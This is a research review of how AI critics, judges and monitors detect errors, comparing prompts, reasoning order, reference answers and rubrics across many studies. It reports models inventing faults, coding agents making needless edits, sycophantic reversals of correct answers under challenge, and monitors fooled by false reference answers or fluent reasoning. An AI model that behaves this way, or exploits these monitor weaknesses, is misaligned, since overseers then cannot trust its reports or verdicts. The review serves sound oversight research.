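With all three prompts, the models gave their verdict first, so a request for an explanation or fix could have affected the verdict, but the explanation or fix itself couldn't. The experiment therefore shows the effect of telling models they must justify their verdict afterwards, and provides little evidence about reasoning before deciding.

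The prediction that extra scrutiny of sound items adds false alarms had little medical evidence behind it. Jin and Chen's models had no opportunity to scrutinise the program in writing before they judged it, so their results may not be the much stronger support they appear to be.

Jin and Chen suggest that a request for a fix leads models to assume that something needs fixing. The wording may also have contributed, because the fix prompt included instructions for a "no" answer but none for a "yes". They tried only one version of each prompt. Testing one that also asked for evidence after a "yes" would help separate these explanations.

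Small differences in wording or model version can greatly change how often a model rejects correct code. In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) also gave GPT-4o the correct HumanEval programs and asked only for a verdict. The model rejected 48% of them, compared with 26% in the later experiment.

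### What happens when the reasons come first?

The 2025 paper also tested two prompts that put the analysis first and dropped the request for a fix. One had the model list what the task required, then check the program against each item. The other had it describe what the program should do and what it did, then compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 28% with the list and 15% with the comparison. But on MBPP, the list raised it from 36% to 52%. The researchers tested only correct programs, so the drops may only mean that the models became more lenient. The new prompts also changed several things besides the order.

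Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, compared asking for reasoning before the verdict with asking for it afterward. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by AI models. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. The second prompt asked the model to trace the signals and timing step by step before giving its verdict. The second prompt cut GPT-4.1's false alarm rate from 58.8% to 19.3%, but raised the share of bugs it missed from 1.8% to 8.8%.

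Mahmud then varied the order and the tracing instruction separately for the three models that had improved most, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Their average results were:

| What the model wrote | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 97% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 97% | 51% | 1.9 |
| Short reason, then verdict | 91% | 28% | 2.0 |
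| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 91% | 18% | 2.3 |

As one would expect, tracing after the verdict did not help. Moving a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and Mahmud concludes that the order matters more than the instruction to trace. Judging by the d′ values, the short reason seems mostly to have made the models more lenient, whereas tracing before the verdict also helped them tell correct designs from buggy ones. The models varied, though, and with the short reason first, d′ fell slightly for GPT-4.1 but rose for Gemma.

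In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its reasoning. For example, Gemma approved a circuit, then explained that it computed the wrong function. When the reasoning came first, the models got all 15 right. Jin and Chen found similar contradictions in 61 GPT-4o responses. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected a program and then described it as if it were correct.

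The most accurate models gained little from the change. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 97.4% of designs with either order and rejected only 1.8% of the correct ones when it gave its verdict first. Some of the other models already reason before they write anything visible, so the order of the text affects their verdicts less. Over-rejection may therefore be becoming less common for simple designs. But most of the designs came from a public test set, so some models may have seen the correct versions in training.

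The effect of order also depends on the task. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that justifying a fact-check before giving the verdict raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports that, with one prompt format, GPT-4 rated a set of dialogues more leniently when it gave its reasons before the score, with an average of 5.34 instead of 3.26. Neither order is necessarily more accurate, but a developer who changes the order may have to reset the threshold.

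### Instructions that imply a fault

Coding agents, which edit programs by themselves, show the effect of a request for a fix more directly. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports about bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone. The agents edited it anyway in these shares of cases:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
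|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 35% | 40% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 44% | 64% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 35% | 53% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 20% | 12% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug did not help unless the instruction also said that they could leave the code alone. More reasoning made little difference. Across four levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits fell only from 38.5% to 34.2%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

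The last instruction also made agents too passive. When a bug was only partly fixed, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 94% of cases, up from 77% when it was given only the bug report. Claude's rate rose from 71% to 81%. Naming inaction as an option seems mainly to have made the agents less willing to change code, whether or not it needed changing.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) developed CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. It caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

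The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also to include trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off. They repeatedly forced CriticGPT to quote another passage of the code and criticise it, producing 28 candidate critiques. They then chose the one with the highest value of

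predicted human rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more of them, so λ acts as a threshold. The procedure also shows how a critic can invent faults, because a model that has to criticise another passage will do so even if nothing is wrong with it.

Human reviewers who could delete or add to CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. But McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that invented bugs and trivial complaints remained common.

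CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers that it had criticised. For about three-quarters of those answers, the second reviewer did not agree that anything was seriously wrong.

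### What have later critics achieved?

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole project and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped GPT-5 both catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold for reporting a bug, by contrast, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Additional thinking mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration.

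Finding bugs that people consider worth fixing is harder. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, then compared the models' reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best result was 20.8% of those bugs found, and no more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched one.

Most of the unmatched reports described real bugs. A panel of models, told to demonstrate each bug with a working example, confirmed 84% of them, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. The maintainers had either not found these bugs or not fixed them. Even a perfect bug finder would match only an estimated 26% to 47% of the time, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years.

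Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest increased the number of bugs it reported from 2,027 to 6,636, and the share of the maintainers' bugs it found from 5.3% to 17.3%. The share of its reports that matched one of the maintainers' bugs stayed at about 7%. Thousands of reports of real but unimportant bugs can burden a maintainer with limited time as much as false alarms do.

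### Testing the proposed fix

A request for a fix has one advantage, which is that a computer can test the fix. Jin and Chen used this to filter out false alarms. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the test set's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. There were four possible outcomes:

- If both versions passed and behaved the same, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepted the original.
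- If the original passed and the fix failed, the fix had broken a working program, so the filter accepted the original.
- If the original failed and the fix passed, the bug was real, so the filter upheld the rejection.
- If both failed, the extra tests might have been wrong. The filter went back to the test set's own tests and let the model reconsider up to twice. If that settled nothing, the rejection stood.

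Averaged across the five models, the filter cut the false alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. The share of missed bugs rose by 2 percentage points or less on each set. (For Gemini it fell on two sets. A filter that only overturns rejections can't cause that, so the runs must have differed in some other way too.)

These results overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because it used the same tests that come with the correct answers. A developer who already has good tests can run them without asking a critic. Without such tests, the filter would have to rely on ones written by a model, and an error in those could uphold a false alarm or clear a buggy program.

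A critic could instead supply an input on which the program fails, as Paina's panel had to do. This removes the need for a complete set of tests, but someone still has to confirm that the task requires a different output from the one the program gives. Otherwise a critic can invent a requirement and "prove" its complaint with an input for which the program's output violates only that requirement.

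### When is a strict critic worth its false alarms?

On MBPP, the fix prompt led GPT-4o to catch 19 more bugs but raise 267 more false alarms, or 14 for each extra bug. Half of the programs were buggy, so the fix prompt was worthwhile only if a missed bug did more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one program in ten were buggy, a missed bug would have to do about 125 times as much harm. Claude on HumanEval raised only about five more false alarms per extra bug, but that figure is very uncertain because it caught just three extra bugs.

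The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If an automatic test follows, the false alarm may waste only a few seconds of computing. If a programmer has to investigate, they could lose an hour and become less likely to read the next warning. If an agent acts on it without checking, the agent changes working code needlessly. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) points out that people must then review and maintain the change, which could also introduce a new bug.

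Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated checks they use in training than from the reviewer that programmers use, because no person has to read each warning during training and catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. But they warn that a model trained to satisfy an overly strict checker may learn to write code that is too cautious.

On some tasks, models miss more faults than they invent, and a stricter prompt may be more useful there. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models checked whether programs had formal properties, such as always finishing. They missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms. They most often missed a violation because they failed to consider the particular inputs or paths through the program that led to it.

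## Can deliberation free an AI overseer from a misleading first impression?

An overseer can start from a wrong impression because it is reviewing its own incorrect verdict. It may also be misled by surface features that suggest quality, such as length or an expert's endorsement, or by persuasive reasoning that the system under review gave for a wrong answer. Reflection sometimes helped doctors recover from a wrong first impression, so it might also help models.

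### Reviewing its own answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can correct themselves without outside help. Each model answered a question, criticised its own answer and answered again. After two rounds, all four models were less accurate than at first on every test. The GPT-4 result that Reitich reworked comes from this paper.

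GPT-3.5 did especially badly on common-sense questions, where one review cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The review must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong answers.

GPT-3.5 could find right answers on a second attempt. In another run, the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right. Accuracy rose to 89.7%, so GPT-3.5 had repaired 57% of its wrong answers, though some repairs were probably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. At that repair rate, it could have spoiled up to 18% of its right answers without lowering its overall accuracy. Without the answer key, it spoiled far more because it couldn't tell which answers needed changing, much as the Dublin medical students couldn't tell which diagnosis fitted best.

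The paper also supports the suspicion that reflection may only make up for a poor first attempt. Earlier researchers had reported that review raised a model's score from 44% to 67% on a writing task with many constraints. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

GPT-3.5 solved school mathematics problems more accurately when a majority vote decided among independent answers than when copies of the model debated their answers. With the same number of answers, voting reached 88.2% and debate reached 83.0%.

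### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking a model "Are you sure?" prompts it to reconsider its answer, but also hints that the answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models with five challenges of this kind, and all ten became less accurate.

GPT-4 was right 88.4% of the time at first. When challenged, it changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so its changes were partly selective. But it had started with 7.6 right answers for every wrong one, so it still changed more right answers than wrong ones. Even if every change to a wrong answer had corrected it, accuracy would have fallen by 5.7 percentage points, close to the 6.4-point fall that the researchers measured.

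Much of the drop came from the hint that the answer was wrong. "Are you sure?" lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. The models also deliberated little, since their typical reply to a challenge was 36 words.

Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones differ widely. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked "Are you sure?" after 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Three of their four models did as follows:

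| Model | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 66.5% → 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 65.5% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 84.5% → 87.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude started out almost equally accurate, but the question halved GPT-5.2's accuracy and left Claude's unchanged. Gemini started with the most correct answers and still became more accurate, because it changed almost none of them to wrong ones. It also corrected the largest share of its wrong answers. This doesn't fit Li's finding, cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct more of their own errors than stronger ones do. But Gemini made only seven corrections, so its correction rate is very uncertain.

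Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of being challenged from the effect of answering twice. They replayed the same conversations with the challenging line and without it (the control), using eleven models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most ran with reasoning off. On moral questions, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points over the control, while mild doubt raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate by 13 points and the doubt by 22. A developer who tests an overseer with one kind of challenge therefore learns little about how it will respond to the other.

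A changed answer can also be either a correction or a new mistake. When challenged on arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

### Does a written rationale make a first verdict harder to abandon?

A model's first answer can influence its second even when nobody challenges the first. Huang and Zhang found moral questions on which a model usually gave one answer but occasionally gave the other. They put the rarer answer into the conversation as the model's own and asked again. The model then gave its usual answer about half as often as in fresh attempts when the conversation included only the verdict, and about 40% as often when it also included a written rationale.

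These questions have no agreed right answers, but the result suggests a precaution for error detection. A developer who wants a second opinion can give the item to a fresh copy of the model that can't see the first verdict, whereas a doctor can't easily forget a first diagnosis.

A model reviewing its own work may also invent faults, as critics do when reviewing the work of others. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, had five models without built-in reasoning review their answers. The reviews improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model saw a problem that didn't exist.

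Reasoning models already do much of this reviewing before they answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of their responses, compared with 3–15% for similar models without reasoning training. The first verdict they show has therefore often been revised already, and asking them to review it may add little.

### Do reasoning models resist surface features better?

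In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), judges chose between two responses or answered factual multiple-choice questions, sometimes with misleading information added. For example, the researchers tested *bandwagon bias* by adding a false claim that most people favoured the worse response. For *authority bias*, they added an expert's supposed endorsement of a wrong answer. Averaged over four sets of items in each case, accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

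| Judge | False majority, response pairs | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −11 |
| Llama 3.3 | −37 | −14 |
| R1-trained Llama (reasoning) | −28 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −7 |

The paper concludes that reasoning gave no protection against bandwagon bias, but its figures are slightly more favourable to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets of pairs, and R1-trained Llama lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of four. With false authority, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its counterpart in one family and more in the other. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason by default, was the least affected by both biases, so something other than reasoning must matter a great deal.

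Small differences here mean little. R1-trained Llama's accuracy on unaltered mathematics questions was 37% in one of the experiments and 57% in another.

The paper reports that reasoning models prefer whichever response comes last, a form of *position bias*, but DeepSeek-V3 had a stronger preference than DeepSeek-R1. On average, V3 was about 35 points more accurate when the better response came last than when it came first, while the difference was 11 points for R1. R1 was also less affected by distraction. On one set of pairs, adding an irrelevant sentence to the better response cut V3's accuracy by 30 points and R1's by 12.

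Wang, Lou and colleagues also found that text resembling deliberation can sway a judge. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses, DeepSeek models became more likely to choose the second. This happened with V3 too, so the weakness isn't specific to reasoning models.

### Less bias, or just steadier verdicts?

Jayarao and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They measured how often Qwen3-4B kept its verdict after they added something irrelevant to the prompt:

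| Addition to the prompt | Safety, reasoning off → on | Mathematics and code, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people prefer one response | 90% → 94% | 84% → 96% |
| The name of a response's supposed author, such as ChatGPT | 95% → 96% | 87% → 97% |
| The supposed author's demographic group | 92% → 94% | 84% → 96% |
| A sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter | 94% → 94% | 84% → 97% |

Reasoning made the verdicts more consistent, and the gains were much larger on mathematics and code, where it also improved accuracy most. But on those tasks, the claim about what most people prefer changed no more verdicts than the sentence about the animal shelter. Without reasoning, the model may have been so unstable that almost any edit to the prompt, or even a second run of the same prompt, would have changed about one verdict in six. The researchers didn't report rerunning the unaltered prompt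 to check.

Qwen3-4B's preference for longer responses was also weaker with reasoning. When another model had padded out the worse response, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict in 74% of pairs without reasoning and 83% with it.

Outside judging, reasoning has been less helpful. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between economic options, and a chain of thought increased the estimated position bias in all four and reversed its direction in one. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that scientific-looking sources with impossible statistics persuaded four models about as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. The models had the evidence they needed to reject those statistics, but a model can catch them by reasoning only if it thinks to check the numbers.

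### Should a judge see the answerer's reasoning?

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it can read how the other system reached its answer. The judges had to give a verdict immediately, so the experiment varied what they read, not how much they thought.

When Qwen3-8B judged a larger Qwen model's answers to 500 factual questions, seeing the reasoning raised the share it accepted from 63.8% to 93.6%. Only 35.6% of the answers were right, so its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The paper's figures imply the following rates for this judge and some stronger ones, first without the answerer's reasoning and then with it:

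| Judge | Answers from | Agreement with the truth | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 55% → 41% | 43% → 9% | 24% → 1% | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 63% → 76% | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 76% → 84% | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% → 52% | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
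| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90% → 56% | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

Qwen3-8B mostly became more lenient. Its discrimination (d′) didn't fall, although the second figure is imprecise because the judge rejected only two right answers.

Tu and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can use the reasoning as evidence. With Qwen3-8B's answers, both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude were right more often after reading it. But their d′ didn't improve, so they seem mainly to have become stricter, which raised their accuracy because 77% of those answers were wrong. With DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, even GPT-4o and Claude became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

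A chain of thought can be wrong from the start and still read well. When asked who the girl in a Green Day music video was, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman, wrote that it should make sure, and then supported the name with an invented story about a fan. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning.

The researchers also added four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning. The share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 91% to 61%, about the same as when it saw no reasoning. The statements did not affect whether the answers were right, so the judge must have been relying partly on how smoothly the reasoning flowed.

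### Can monitors fault an argument with the right conclusion?

A monitor that reads another model's reasoning can check only the conclusion and skip the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how far monitors do this. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions. 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

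Eight monitors looked for the first false step in each solution, with or without being given the correct answer. Being given the correct answer raised their average catch rate by 30 percentage points on solutions that reached a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, the rate fell from 52% to 44%, a change that could be due to chance. The prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain an error.

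Even without the answer, the monitors were poor at checking the argument. They flagged 52% of those 24 flawed solutions but also about 34% of the sound ones. However, many of the errors were harmless, and the argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions fixed and gave seven of the monitors a false answer presented as "known correct". When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of such solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the exact error without help. Given the false answer, the monitors passed the solution in 55% of those cases.

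Stronger monitors were no safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of wrong solutions when it had no answer, but only 27% when it had one. For Claude Fable 5, the share fell from 83% to 19%.

A false answer also caused false alarms. When it contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the monitor located the error in a step in the middle of the argument. The monitors apparently inferred that something must be wrong and then picked a step to flag.

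It can be rational to trust an answer that the prompt describes as known to be correct, but reference answers can be wrong by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from the public test they used and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective.

### How does this compare with reflection in doctors?

The medical and AI results are most alike in showing a general benefit from reflection. In Mamede's availability experiment, residents who had no bias to correct also improved. Wang, Lou and colleagues found a similar effect when they told AI judges to check themselves for bias without naming a particular kind. On chemistry questions, the judges' average accuracy was 50% with or without a false claim about the majority's choice. The self-check still raised accuracy to 58%, so it must have done something other than remove the bias.

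The self-check also helped on one set of response pairs where the claim had cut average accuracy from 64% to 47%. It brought accuracy back to 57%, recovering a little over half of the loss, while a prompt that named the biases recovered all of it. Reflection recovered three-quarters of the second-year residents' loss, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

A second similarity is that a specific step may help where more thinking in general doesn't. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on management decisions designed to trigger six biases, including *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model. But telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five relevant items (p = 0.057).

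This is only a weak test of long deliberation, because some models used little of the extra allowance. Allowed up to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 and GPT-5.1 averaged 118. Four of the six biases also tended to run opposite to the human ones, so a remedy designed for people might push a model further from the right answer.

The comparison is weakest for persuasive reasoning and false reference answers. In the closest medical experiment, residents saw a referring doctor's wrong diagnosis and endorsed it less often after reflecting. But their procedure made them look for contrary evidence, and nobody had told them the referral was correct. Tu's judges answered immediately, and Yeadon's experiment didn't vary how long the monitors reasoned. A direct test would give the same monitors the same false answers and have some of them list the evidence against each solution before reaching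 a verdict.

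## Do checklists, rubrics and reference answers help AI overseers more than free reasoning?

A store's loyalty card takes $1 off the next purchase for every $20 spent. A customer who spent $80 last time now buys $43 of goods, uses the rewards and adds a coupon worth twice as much as the rewards. The rewards are worth $4 and the coupon $8, so the customer pays $31. A language model read "twice" as "half" and valued the coupon at $2, which makes the price $37. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, use this solution as an example of a misread question. An overseer could check it under any of four prompts:

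| Prompt | What it adds | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | Room to work, but no information | Solve the problem, or notice the misreading |
| "Look carefully for mistakes" | A hint that there may be a mistake | The same |
| "Check that the coupon has the value the question gives it" | Where to look | Compare "twice" in the question with "half" in the solution |
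| "Compare with this solution: rewards $4, coupon $8, price $31" | The right values | Decide whether a different number is a mistake |

Anyone can write the first two prompts once and use them for every item. The checklist and the reference solution require a person or another model to understand the specific problem first. A list of common error types, such as misread instructions and wrong calculations, is a compromise that takes less work because it applies to many problems. A *rubric*, or marking scheme, sets out what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns.

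### Free reasoning or a comparison?

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) compared ways of grading competition mathematics, using five models and solutions that people had also graded. Free reasoning often made the models' grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. When the prompt gave the reasoning a fixed structure, agreement recovered and often exceeded that of judges that scored directly, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

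The most reliable method was to have the judge compare the solution with a reference answer. It ranked first for three of the five models and in the top three for the other two. Elaborate procedures, such as having models debate the grade, did worse than simpler ones.

Free reasoning can make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were generally less consistent on easy comparisons when they gave a verdict without explaining it first. On hard comparisons, weaker judges were often much less consistent without the explanation, while a few of the strongest were equally consistent or slightly more so.

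*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading methods, partly on 1,000 solutions to 500 problems from one of the ICLR study's benchmarks. Comparison with a reference was again the best single method on average, but another method was best in 76% of cases. Much of this could be luck, since if all 13 methods were equally good and made random errors, any one of them would fail to come first in 12 cases out of 13, or 92%. There is better evidence that the right method depends on the problem: the researchers trained a small model to pick a method from only the problem and the reference answer, and it reduced the average squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single method.

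### Marking schemes and reference solutions

Asking a model to compare a solution with a reference gives it information and changes its procedure. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of the information more directly. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Six models then scored proofs from this set with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither.

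Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives 1 point for reducing it to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further steps, and it caps the score at 5 if a key part of the proof is flawed. The table shows how far each model's scores were from the experts' on average, in points:

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
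|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme and the reference solution each helped every model, but the scheme helped much more. Without either, all six models were too generous, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points on average. The scheme did more than make them uniformly stricter, because it also improved how well they ranked proofs of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1's rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.10 to 0.45, and the other five models improved too. With both the scheme and the solution, o3 gave good proofs higher scores, by 0.8 points on average, and poor proofs lower ones.

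Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme helped only o3. It made all six models more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This corrected o3, which was too harsh with the scheme alone, but four of the others were already too generous. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that grades proofs during training. Adding a reference solution to its marking scheme made its grades match Gemini 3 Pro's slightly less closely.

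Ma's results probably overstate how much a marking scheme helps a judge find errors. The experts had used the same schemes, so a judge given one also had the experts' way of dividing up the points. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its scores moved further from the experts'.

Reference answers may matter most when the judge can't solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) warns that judges without human-written references are least reliable on the hardest questions, and that a weak judge becomes less reliable as the model it grades gets stronger.

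### How often does a reference have to be right?

A judge that relies on a reference will also follow a wrong one, as the physics monitors did when they had a false "known correct" answer. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured what this does to marks. Five models marked 1,151 AI-written answers to school and textbook physics questions. The researchers averaged the five marks for each answer and compared the result with human marks. The average error, as a share of the marks available, was:

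- 12.7% without a reference solution
- 8.3% with a correct one
- 31.6% with a false one, which the researchers made by changes such as flipping a sign or doubling a number.

If a share p of an answer key is right, the expected error is

8.3p + 31.6(1 − p)

This is below 12.7 only when p is above about 81%. Most answer keys are better than that, but the flawed key to the physics monitors' test may be only slightly better. The 81% is approximate, partly because Yeadon and colleagues told the models to be stricter when given a solution.

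An answer can also differ from the reference because it uses another valid method. The grading prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) therefore states that a student's answer doesn't have to match the sample solution. This instruction protects unusual but correct work, but it does little to protect a correct answer when the reference is wrong.

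Some tasks, such as marking physics essays, have no right answer to supply. The models gave these essays an average of 52 marks out of 100 without guidance and 54 with the marking guidance, compared with the human markers' 66. Adding example essays with their marks showed the models roughly what marks to give, which raised their average to 64 and greatly reduced their error. But their ranking of the essays still had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The human markers hardly agreed with each other on the ranking (their average correlation was 0.05), so there may have been little agreement for a model to match.

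### Does a list of error types improve discrimination?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find faults in explanations. Each explanation described a picture and a short social scenario, then gave reasoning that led to a moral verdict. The researchers made flawed versions by removing an important step (an omission), adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

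They compared three prompts for the judge. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The list prompt defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. The omission prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | False alarm rate | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught | d′ for omissions |
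|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.3 |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.6 |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.3 |

The list improved discrimination. It more than doubled the catch rate for omissions without adding false alarms, which a lower threshold alone can't do.

The omission prompt, by contrast, helped no more than lowering the judge's threshold would have. With the list, the judge would have caught about 95% of omissions if its threshold had been lowered until it flagged 50% of sound explanations. With the omission prompt, it caught 90% at that false alarm rate, and it caught fewer contradictions and inventions than with the list. Park and colleagues suggest that the prompt led the judge to see omissions everywhere.

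Even an overseer that mostly deals with omissions would gain little from using the omission prompt instead of the list. Suppose seven in ten errors are omissions and the rest are split evenly between the other two types. The list would catch 85% of all errors and the omission prompt 87%. Among 1,000 explanations, half flawed, the omission prompt would catch about 12 more errors and raise 150 more false alarms.

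Repeating the generic question did not work as well as using the list. When the researchers asked it five times about each explanation, the models found only 42% of the omissions at least once. In another study, 800 participants who were asked the same question caught 39% of omissions but more than 65% of contradictions and inventions.

### What happened when a monitor had a list?

Wang and colleagues tested a longer list on a monitor that reads another model's reasoning one step at a time. The list has nine types of error, including calculation errors, missing constraints, endless loops and drifting away from the question. The researchers compared it with an otherwise similar prompt that had no list and didn't ask for the type of error. They used 450 flawed chains of thought, and the monitor succeeded only if it identified the first bad step. This is harder than merely flagging the chain,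 so a monitor's catch rate could be higher than its score:

| Monitor | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.1% | 87.1% |
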